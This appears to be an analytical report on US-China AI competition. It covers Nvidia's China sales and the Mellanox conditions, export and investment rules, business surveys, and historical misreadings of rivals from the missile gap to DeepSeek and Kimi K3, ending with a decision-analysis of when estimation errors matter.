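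Losing these sales also hurts Nvidia less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that customers' plans implied sales would double the following year, but that shortages would limit growth to about 70 per cent. She also said the H200 shipments to China lowered the company's profit margin. Nvidia had been unable to pass on any of the 25 per cent American tariff to its customers. Sales to China therefore make most sense as a way to keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software.

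Nvidia's warnings to investors about Chinese rivals have become firmer. In August 2025 it said it "would be effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not create a competitive product that Washington approved. Shares in two Chinese companies rose in the next day's trading, the chipmaker SMIC by 10.4 per cent and the AI chip company Cambricon by 15.7 per cent, Fortune (2025) reported. By May 2026 Nvidia said that it was effectively foreclosed, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide". That month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, Patel reported on the technology site eWeek.

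These warnings are useful evidence, but they aren't neutral. Companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors, which discourages them from inventing risks, but they also have reason to list every danger. Nvidia's account of its rivals also supports its case for looser controls. One independent sign of progress is LongCat 2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips and that it soon ranked among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a large company can train a widely used model without Nvidia's chips, though China may not have enough chips for every large company to do so.

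### The conditions Nvidia accepted from Beijing

Nvidia also made promises to Beijing that later conflicted with American rules. In 2020 it needed approval from China's market regulator to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment links many servers into one fast system. Mellanox had earned $372 million of its $1.3 billion revenue in China the year before. Nvidia had good reason to take the regulator seriously. In 2018 Qualcomm had failed to get Chinese approval to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP for $44 billion, so it abandoned the purchase and paid a $2 billion fee.

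China's regulator approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox on seven conditions, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026). One required Nvidia to keep supplying China with its AI processors and Mellanox's networking equipment. The regulator withheld the last two conditions from the published decision. Lawyers at Akin Gump suggested at the time that it might have done so for national security reasons.

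Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees on December 2, 2026, that Nvidia had agreed to an unpublished condition not to move key Mellanox technology from Israel to the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese regulators didn't want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and so cut off Chinese customers. Moving the technology might have given American authorities more control over exports.

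The promise is early evidence of Beijing's intentions. Two years before Washington restricted AI chips, Chinese officials were trying to protect their access to equipment that makes those chips more useful. American officials who knew of the promise could have expected Beijing to prepare for controls as well as protest them.

The published supply condition became a problem after the export controls began, because Nvidia had to offer China weaker chips to comply with American law. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator preliminarily found that this discriminated against Chinese customers and broke the terms of the Mellanox approval. Nvidia warns investors that it could face fines or restrictions on its networking business. The finding may have been partly a bargaining move, since Beijing announced it during US-China trade talks in Madrid.

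CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) makes a more serious charge, that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around American export controls. The evidence is incomplete. Chinese filings show that Greattown, which is majority-owned by a state fund, linked about 1,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips with Mellanox equipment. The filings date from after Washington banned H800 sales to China, but they don't establish when the chips arrived. They also show that good networking can make restricted or weaker chips more useful, which officials would miss if they only counted processors.

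Critics also object to the secrecy. CBS found that Nvidia didn't tell investors about the agreement for more than three years. The secrecy makes Nvidia's public advice on China harder to judge, because officials and investors may not know what the company has promised there. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told CBS that any deal giving Beijing leverage over Nvidia is a security problem for the United States.

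About two weeks before Teter testified, Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls, to which the company's compliance teams report directly. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Zhang Xiaorong warning that Nvidia may now restrict itself more than the law requires. A cautious board could reasonably do that, since the $2.4 billion of licensed sales made up only about 2 per cent of data-centre revenue that quarter.

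### Phones and cars that need Chinese AI

Foreign phone and car makers often have to buy Chinese AI to sell their products in China. JPMorganChase notes that Beijing has blocked American models from operating there. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public also generally have to register it with the authorities, so most foreign manufacturers look for a local partner whose models are already registered.

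Apple spent months on that search. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 had shaken American markets, The Information reported that Apple had considered Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek before choosing Alibaba. Apple reportedly rejected DeepSeek because it lacked the staff and experience to support a customer of Apple's size. For Apple, a partner's capability included whether it could run a reliable service for millions of phones, which a test of its model wouldn't measure.

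Apple also had to judge the political risk in Washington and Beijing. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership that month. In May, The New York Times reported that White House and congressional officials were worried that the deal would help Alibaba improve its AI and extend the reach of censored chatbots. The Financial Times reported in June that China's internet regulator was holding up approval during the trade dispute, which delayed the product's release to customers.

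BMW announced in March 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen would power the voice assistant in its new generation of cars built in China from 2026. A month later it said it would also add DeepSeek's AI to its cars in China. BMW judged that Chinese models handle Chinese speech and local services well enough for a luxury car. Using two developers also reduces the risk of choosing badly because, as Gul points out, dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models and strong newcomers appear with little warning.

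The political risk for BMW is mainly in its other markets. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bars cars with certain Chinese connectivity or automated-driving software from the American market, starting with model year 2027. A voice assistant would not necessarily break that rule, but BMW has good reason to keep the software in cars it sells in China separate from the software in cars it sells in the United States.

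Tesla made a similar choice even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, owns a competing AI developer. In August 2025, Tesla's Chinese website said that its cars' voice assistant would use ByteDance's Doubao for commands and DeepSeek for conversation. American Teslas use Grok, from Musk's company. Tesla's choice mostly reflects what a company can legally offer Chinese drivers, so it is weak evidence that Doubao or DeepSeek is better than Grok.

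Companies that sell many units in China can more easily afford a separate Chinese version of an AI feature. If that version costs $20 million to build and maintain, a carmaker that sells 500,000 cars in China would pay $40 a car, while a machinery maker that sells 2,000 machines there would pay $10,000 a machine. The machinery maker may do better to let customers connect a model of their choice, which also leaves those customers to deal with the political risk.

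### How investors decide what they may fund

The US limits American investment in Chinese AI. President Biden ordered the limits in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule requires investors to report some deals and bans others, depending partly on how much computing power was used to train an AI system and what the system is for.

| Test | Investors must report the deal | Investors may not make the deal |
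|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences |
| Purpose | Uses such as hacking tools, digital forensics or controlling robots | Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use |

A fund first has to determine whether the rule treats the company as Chinese, which can include firms outside China with Chinese owners, and then find out what the company develops and for whom. Funds are expected to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry, so they cannot protect themselves by avoiding awkward questions. Purchases of publicly traded shares are generally exempt, so a fund might be able to buy a listed developer's shares even when it could not finance the same company privately.

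For a model whose developer publishes its size and training data, an investor can estimate the computing with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well above the reporting threshold but only a third of the level that triggers the ban. A model of the same size trained on three times as much text would fall just short of that level. The investor therefore has to consider both the company's current model and its next one, particularly if the money will pay for more chips.

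The computing threshold is also a crude measure of capability. Distillation can give a developer a strong model with less computing, so a deal could fall outside the ban even if the resulting model were dangerous. The test of purpose can catch some of these deals, but applying it requires judging intention.

The American venture firm Benchmark tested these limits in 2025, when it led a $75 million investment in Manus at a valuation of about $500 million. Its lawyers reportedly concluded that the rule didn't apply because Manus built its product on other companies' models rather than developing its own. The Treasury still asked Benchmark about the deal, Semafor reported. Meta later bought Manus for $2 billion, about four times that valuation, but Beijing ordered the sale unwound, which put the gain at risk. That order turned out to be a larger danger to Benchmark's investment than the American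 rules its lawyers had analysed.

Beijing can also stop a deal by not approving it in time. In August 2023 Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese approval had not arrived by the deadline, and it paid Tower $353 million. Washington can block even a small deal if officials are worried about the technology or its owner. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, which he said was controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip assets it had bought from the American firm Emcore for about $3 million.

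Congress made the investment limits more durable by writing them into statute in a law signed in December 2025. The law also extended them to other technologies, such as hypersonic systems, and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations. That period ends in March 2027, so a fund raising money now must plan for rules that could change while it makes its first investments. Some firms have stopped trying to satisfy both governments from one organisation. Sequoia Capital announced in 2023 that its Chinese and American businesses would separate, and the Chinese one became HongShan.

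### What business surveys reveal about separation

Surveys suggest that many companies are reducing their exposure to China, though few are leaving altogether. The US-China Business Council surveyed 130 member companies between March and May 2025. It found that 27 per cent had moved some operations out of China or planned to, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. About 40 per cent said American export controls had hurt them, through lost sales or a reputation as unreliable suppliers. Yet 82 per cent had made a profit in China in 2024.

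The American Chamber of Commerce in China got a similar result in late 2024, when about 30 per cent of 368 members were considering moving production or sourcing elsewhere or had started to. Only 38 per cent of the 503 companies in the European Union Chamber of Commerce's 2025 survey planned to expand in China that year, a record low.

Small samples make the exact figures uncertain. If the council's 130 companies were a random sample of a much larger group, the true share moving operations could be from about 19 to 35 per cent. The companies were also members that chose to answer, and those that had already left China would be less likely to take part. The similar results from two American groups are better evidence than the one-year rise in either group's results.

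None of these figures isolates AI, and companies can move research into China even as their appetite for investing there falls. Volkswagen, for example, said in November 2025 that its centre in Hefei could develop and test new cars without relying on Germany. It was separating its Chinese business by giving it more engineers and freedom. A survey would miss this kind of separation if it covered only whether companies are leaving.

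A company that does AI research in China also has to consider whether it can take the results out of the country. Beijing's October 2026 draft export rules would require approval to transfer some AI technologies abroad. How strictly Beijing applies the rules would matter much more to a research centre that improves the parent company's products worldwide than to one that designs products only for Chinese customers, which would have little to transfer. Surveys would be more useful if they had separate questions about these two kinds of research.

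### Testing JPMorgan's warning signs

JPMorganChase's May 2026 framework is meant to give companies earlier warning than surveys or headlines can. It covers seven areas: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, social and economic effects, and military and security uses. For most of them, the bank judges which country has the advantage and which way the balance is moving. These judgements are qualitative, so the scorecard doesn't measure how large the advantage is.

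The framework is useful because it follows leading indicators, which change before the outcome a company cares about. More power for data centres, for example, could affect which models a country can train years later. The areas also influence one another. Energy limits how many chips a country can run, money pays for both, and wide use of models produces data and revenue for building the next generation of models.

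The hardware watchlist covers whether Washington will tighten or relax its export controls, whether allies will follow, and whether China can make advanced chips in large quantities without the best lithography machines. JPMorgan's analysts expect no Chinese supplier to threaten ASML, the Dutch leader in those machines, for at least a decade. A toolmaker could use that estimate to plan for Chinese competition, but it would need a separate forecast of export policy because some members of Congress want to extend the controls to older machines.

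The two items on the policy watchlist are whether Anthropic's Mythos would make the risks of AI visible enough to build support for tighter export controls or for cooperation with China, and what Congress would do about national AI legislation that summer.

JPMorgan published the framework six months before the November 2026 rule on remote access, so the rule is a good test of it. The bank had noted that Congress was considering tighter regulation of remote access, so a careful reader would have known that rented chips were a possible target. The question about Mythos was also a sign that attitudes in Washington were changing.

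But a company could not have learned from the framework that the rule was likely, or when to expect it. The company would need to predict whether controls will tighten or relax, and the indicator allows for both without giving a reason to expect either. Other parts of the report might have misled a reader into expecting no major new control just before Trump met Xi. JPMorgan described a period of informal restraint between the two governments and said that Washington was reluctant to retaliate while it depended on Chinese minerals.

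The framework also focused on Congress, but the Commerce Department issued the rule. Nvidia likewise warned in its August filing that a bill on remote access could stop cloud companies from serving customers with Chinese parent companies, but the restriction came through a regulation, which did not require a vote in Congress.

More specific signs would have worked better. Kimi K3's release in July raised the question of where Moonshot had found its computing power, and by August an American agency was mapping Chinese rentals of Nvidia chips. A company could have decided in advance that, if it saw both a strong new Chinese model and such a review, it would raise its estimate of the chance of a rule within six months from, say, 20 per cent to 50 per cent. It could also have decided what to do at 50 per cent, for example to stop signing long leases with Chinese customers.

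A data-centre operator in Malaysia that acted on the August review would have had about six months to find other tenants or prepare a licence application before the February 2027 deadline, rather than the three months it would have had if it had waited for the rule.

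## Past misreadings and what they cost

American officials and investors have misread the signs of a rival's technological strength, sometimes overrating it and sometimes underrating it, and both errors have been expensive.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, but it had four launchers by mid-1961.

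The agencies lowered their figures over the next two years, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the February 1960 estimate with the true numbers.

| Date | Agencies' estimate of launchers | Air Force estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
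| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The agencies had good evidence about the missile because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. In early 1960 they had not identified any launch sites. They reasoned correctly that this didn't prove there were none, since they could not watch most of the country, but they then gave too much weight to weaker evidence, such as Soviet boasts. When Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

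The missile gap debate in Washington was partly about whether to estimate Soviet capabilities or intentions. In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what Moscow intended to build rather than what it could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed. The new method was better in principle, but the agencies had no good evidence of Soviet plans, so they still overestimated the 1961 force by a factor of at least 35.

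New aerial and satellite photography eventually gave the agencies a more accurate count, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. In September 1961 the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. It explained that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Moscow had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller one. The Soviet Union did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. With better evidence, the agencies also forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91.

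The Air Force still disagreed and expected about 250. One of its reasons was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The Air Force was inferring capability from conduct, which was unsafe because a weak state can bluff.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 launchers on submarines. He conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. However, the mistaken estimates explain only part of the build-up, because most of it came after the agencies had corrected them.

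### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in several industries, and many Americans feared that computing would be next.

In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, Salisbury (2020) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this fear to win support for its Strategic Computing Program. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993, and promised the armed forces a self-driving land vehicle, a computer assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles, all supposed to lead towards general machine intelligence.

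Neither country got what it wanted. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that Japan spent 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that buyers ignored the resulting computer even in Japan, and that the government ended its support in 1992. DARPA's systems worked in narrow settings but could not be adapted to others. For example, a vision system that helped a vehicle navigate was no use in a factory. By 1990 the programme had dropped its AI goals.

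The United States had therefore spent more than twice as much as Japan to counter a threat that never materialised. Some of the money produced useful results, including speech recognition that armed forces and companies adopted. The Japanese project also trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a 1992 New York Times article reproduced by Thayer Watkins. Under Ding's theory of diffusion, those engineers could have been more valuable than the computer.

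Americans had treated the Japanese government's target as a forecast and assumed that a country good at making electronics would be equally good at a very different kind of research. But DARPA already had its own reasons to want the programme, and the Japanese threat made it easier to win support for it. A Pentagon advisory board had ranked AI second among promising military technologies in 1981, before the Japanese project began.

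### Huawei's phone chip

The opposite error is to assume that a rival cannot do something it is about to do. On August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. The US controls of October 2022 were meant to stop Chinese factories from advancing beyond about 14 nanometres, which is two generations older than the 7-nanometre process.

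TechInsights had published a warning more than a year before, when it reported in July 2022 that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin. That chip was small and simple, so analysts had some reason to doubt that SMIC could produce a complicated phone processor in large numbers. SMIC did so with older lithography machines by printing some layers in several steps, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

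Raimondo told Congress that September that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". Some Republicans wanted to cut off all exports to Huawei and SMIC, while opponents of the controls said the phone proved that the controls had failed. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in October, but it had been preparing to do so before the phone appeared.

Huawei went on to sell millions of the phones, so production was on a larger scale than Raimondo's answer suggested. Officials had underestimated how advanced a chip China could make. However, AI processors are harder to make in quantity than phone processors, and critics then overestimated how many chips China could make. Huawei produces few AI processors compared with Nvidia, which suggests that the controls limited the number of Chinese AI chips even though they didn't stop SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres.

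### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI released a comparable model. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, and it lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

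Investors were alarmed by DeepSeek's apparent costs as well as its skill. The figure that spread was $5.6 million, which came from a paper on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek had published the paper a month earlier, and its calculation was simple:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

Renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost this much. According to the paper, the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, data and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

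DeepSeek's total spending was far higher. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, those chips alone would cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Though uncertain, this is the kind of figure to compare with an American company's total budget.

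The $5.6 million is comparable only to the cost of another model's final training run. Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's run was therefore several times cheaper, rather than the hundreds of times that many people concluded. Amodei runs a competitor and had reason to play down the difference, but CAISI also later found that DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones on cost.

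American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Investors who sold on the day of the panic lost the most.

People in Washington mostly took R1 as support for what they already believed. Amodei argued that it made chip controls more important, while opponents of the controls thought it showed the controls were useless. David Sacks said it proved that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI, which Sacks thought had held back American companies. But Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, as Transformer points out, so the model could not have been his reason.

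### Whether anyone had learned by the time of Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, investors reacted much as they had to R1. The next day, share indexes fell by more than 6 per cent in South Korea and Taiwan and by 4 per cent in Japan, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). An index of chipmakers lost about 10 per cent that week, InternetUA reports. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes market analyst Tony Sycamore as saying that estimates of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. Chip shares had already been volatile, so Kimi K3 may not explain the whole fall.

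Investors again feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. Moonshot's experience suggested the opposite. Within 48 hours it stopped accepting new subscribers because their requests were close to overloading its computers, according to 凤凰网's *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported that week that analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising. It did, at least for the rest of the year, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue reported in November was double that of a year earlier.

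Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), one of the first press reports, opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The article relied heavily on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for building web pages with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of votes between the two models. That is a real success in building web pages, but it is poor evidence about AI as a whole. Axios did add that American companies had newer models on the way that might restore some of their lead.

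DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and Beijing responded by accusing Washington of "technological bullying". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also said the company had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly answered that charge by late July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

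The government did learn to test faster. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek about eight months after R1 came out, but CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published results for Kimi K3 within a week. In the tests, the model was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. The agencies warned that its overall cyber score was less certain than those of other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Trump and Bessent had made their threats before the results appeared.

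Later rankings contradicted the claim that the American lead had gone. By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The model hadn't become worse, so the drop shows only that American companies kept improving theirs. In December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

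A less dramatic estimate held up better. Within days of the release, before testing Kimi K3, the UK institute reported that earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks (Import AI, 2026). The Decoder judged Kimi K3's results consistent with that range. An official who had relied on it would have had little to revise when the results came out.

### Why analysts get rivals wrong

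Analysts often assume that a rival thinks as they do. American estimators valued ICBMs so highly that they expected Moscow to deploy them in large numbers as soon as it could. In 2025 the Trump administration expected China to buy Nvidia's H20 and then H200 chips, as an American company short of computing power would, but Beijing cared more about its own chip industry. Transformer argues that Americans have made the same mistake about Beijing's ultimate goals by projecting Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about AGI onto China.

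Planning for the worst case is another common cause of misreadings. McNamara said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case", which makes sense for a force that has to survive a nuclear attack. It is a poor rule for chip exports because each side of the dispute has its own worst case. Officials who most fear that Huawei will make millions of chips may allow H200 sales to keep customers away from Huawei, while those who most fear that China's armed forces will use the H200s will refuse.

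Adding worst cases together also produces an unlikely total. ChinaTalk's upper figure for China's total compute, 4.8 million H100-equivalents, is roughly the sum of the upper figures for all four sources. If each source has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its upper figure, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four do so is one in 160,000. The errors may be linked, since weak enforcement would increase both smuggling and rentals, but a planner who uses 4.8 million is still preparing for something unlikely.

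Treating a country as a single actor can lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate what it will achieve. In the 1980s Americans spoke of "Japan Inc.", as if companies would follow the trade ministry's plan, but Japanese firms did not want the ministry's computer. Before 2025, analysts who judged Chinese AI by state plans and the largest technology companies had little reason to watch DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund. The national AI fund did not invest in it until 2026.

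An accurate figure can mislead when it is applied too broadly. CAISI's April 2026 estimate of an eight-month lag described one DeepSeek model, but Axios reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in such estimates as if they covered all of China. A different Chinese company then released a stronger model. Price comparisons caused similar confusion that July. Axios put the price of Kimi K3 at 40 per cent below that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that Chinese models cost a tenth as much as frontier American ones. Both could be right about different pairs of models, but a company that budgeted for a 90 per cent saving and got 40 per cent would spend six times what it had planned.

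### Sources with a stake

The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet ones. In a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that its officers "weren't intentionally trying to mislead anybody" and had misinterpreted limited data. Interests can influence how even honest people interpret weak evidence.

AI companies have cited China to support many kinds of requests. Transformer traces the practice to at least 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese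 ones.

Defence suppliers made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Companies have also cited China when opposing regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its requests for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million,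 partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority.

Companies attach the argument to requests that have little else in common, which is strong evidence that they find it useful but weaker evidence that it changes decisions. California's governor vetoed the safety bill, but the reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the technology was also improving quickly. The argument's vagueness makes its effect harder to trace. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, found that politicians and executives rarely specified what they feared from a China equipped with AI.

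The companies answer that the danger is real. Altman wrote in 2024 that authoritarian and democratic countries were competing to control AI, and that authoritarian governments would use it for surveillance and cyberattacks. Opponents of state regulation say that differing local laws would slow American developers while Chinese ones advanced. Anthropic points out that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies with Chinese owners.

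Chinese developers advanced faster than many officials expected, so R1 and Kimi K3 support the companies' general warning, but not specific claims such as Altman's in 2017, for which no public evidence has appeared. Anthropic's sacrifice is a good sign that it believes what it says, though the same policy denies its Chinese competitors access to its models.

Officials can take advantage of the companies' conflicting interests. Nvidia and Anthropic both describe a contest with China but draw opposite conclusions about chip sales, so each has a motive to find errors in the other's evidence. They have less reason to challenge claims they agree on, such as the existence of a race, so officials need sources with no commercial stake to assess those claims.

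### How Beijing misreads Washington

Chinese officials make similar mistakes. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He later told the Senate he was certain that Trump had not intended to attack.

Beijing also tends to treat the United States as a single actor. When Amodei called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, China's Ministry of Commerce took one executive's view as proof of what the US government wants. The same week, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could help people turn software flaws into weapons, ABC News reports. He was right about the capability, but if Chinese officials assume the US government directs these products, they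 may mistake a commercial release for a hostile act. The CIA's reported briefings to AI companies make that mistake easier to make.

The language American officials use contributes to the problem. Trump's AI Action Plan opened by saying that the United States was racing for "global dominance". Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is largely a commercial aim. But a Chinese reader could easily take "global dominance" to mean a military one. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, according to Transformer.

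Chinese leaders who believe that Washington wants to hold China back in AI are not misreading US policy, however. Jake Sullivan said publicly in 2022 that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible. But Chinese leaders would be wrong to conclude that every American restriction has this purpose, or that no American official would accept limits on both countries.

### When an error changes the decision

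Many errors do no harm, because a better estimate would have led to the same choice. Suppose an official must choose between tight and loose chip controls without knowing whether controls hold back Chinese AI. The table gives invented losses, where lower is better.

| | Controls work | Controls don't work |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight controls** | 1 | 4 |
| **Loose controls** | 6 | 1 |

The largest loss, 6, comes from selling China chips when withholding them would have preserved the American lead. The loss from tight controls that don't work is 4, because American companies lose sales and China builds its own industry anyway.

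Let p be the chance that controls work. The expected loss is p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p with tight controls and 6p + (1 − p) = 1 + 5p with loose ones. The two are equal when p is 37.5 per cent, and tight controls are better when p is higher.

| True chance that controls work | Official's estimate | Choice | Extra expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | Tight | None |
| 30% | 45% | Tight | 0.6 |
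| 80% | 30% | Loose | 3.4 |

The first official's estimate is off by 30 percentage points, but the error does no harm because the estimate is still on the right side of the decision threshold. The second official's estimate is off by only 15 points but falls on the wrong side. The third official's error does the most harm because the estimate is on the wrong side and the true chance is far from the threshold.

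An error in an assessment matters most when correcting it would change a decision. For example, the Commerce Department's figure for Huawei chips in 2025 was 200,000, too low if Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is right. An official who was 70 per cent confident in the export controls might drop to 50 per cent on seeing the higher number, and would still keep them tight. One who started at 45 per cent might drop to 30 per cent and should then change policy.

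Better evidence is therefore worth most to people whose estimates are close to the point where the best choice changes. For an official who sees a 40 per cent chance that controls work, tight controls have an expected loss of 2.8. An official who knew for certain whether controls worked could always limit the loss to 1, so certainty would be worth 1.8. At 90 per cent, it would be worth only 0.3.

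The threshold for changing policy also depends on the estimated losses, which officials can misjudge too. If Chinese retaliation raised the loss from failed tight controls from 4 to 6, the threshold would rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent. An official who put the chance at 45 per cent would then have to change policy, despite having learned nothing new about China's chips.

### Which safeguards work

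The agencies that produced the missile-gap estimates shared their evidence, recorded dissents and consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, according to the CIA. These usual safeguards did not prevent the error, because everyone was interpreting the same thin evidence. New photographs corrected it. For AI, the nearest equivalents to those photographs are quick independent tests of models and reliable counts of chips.

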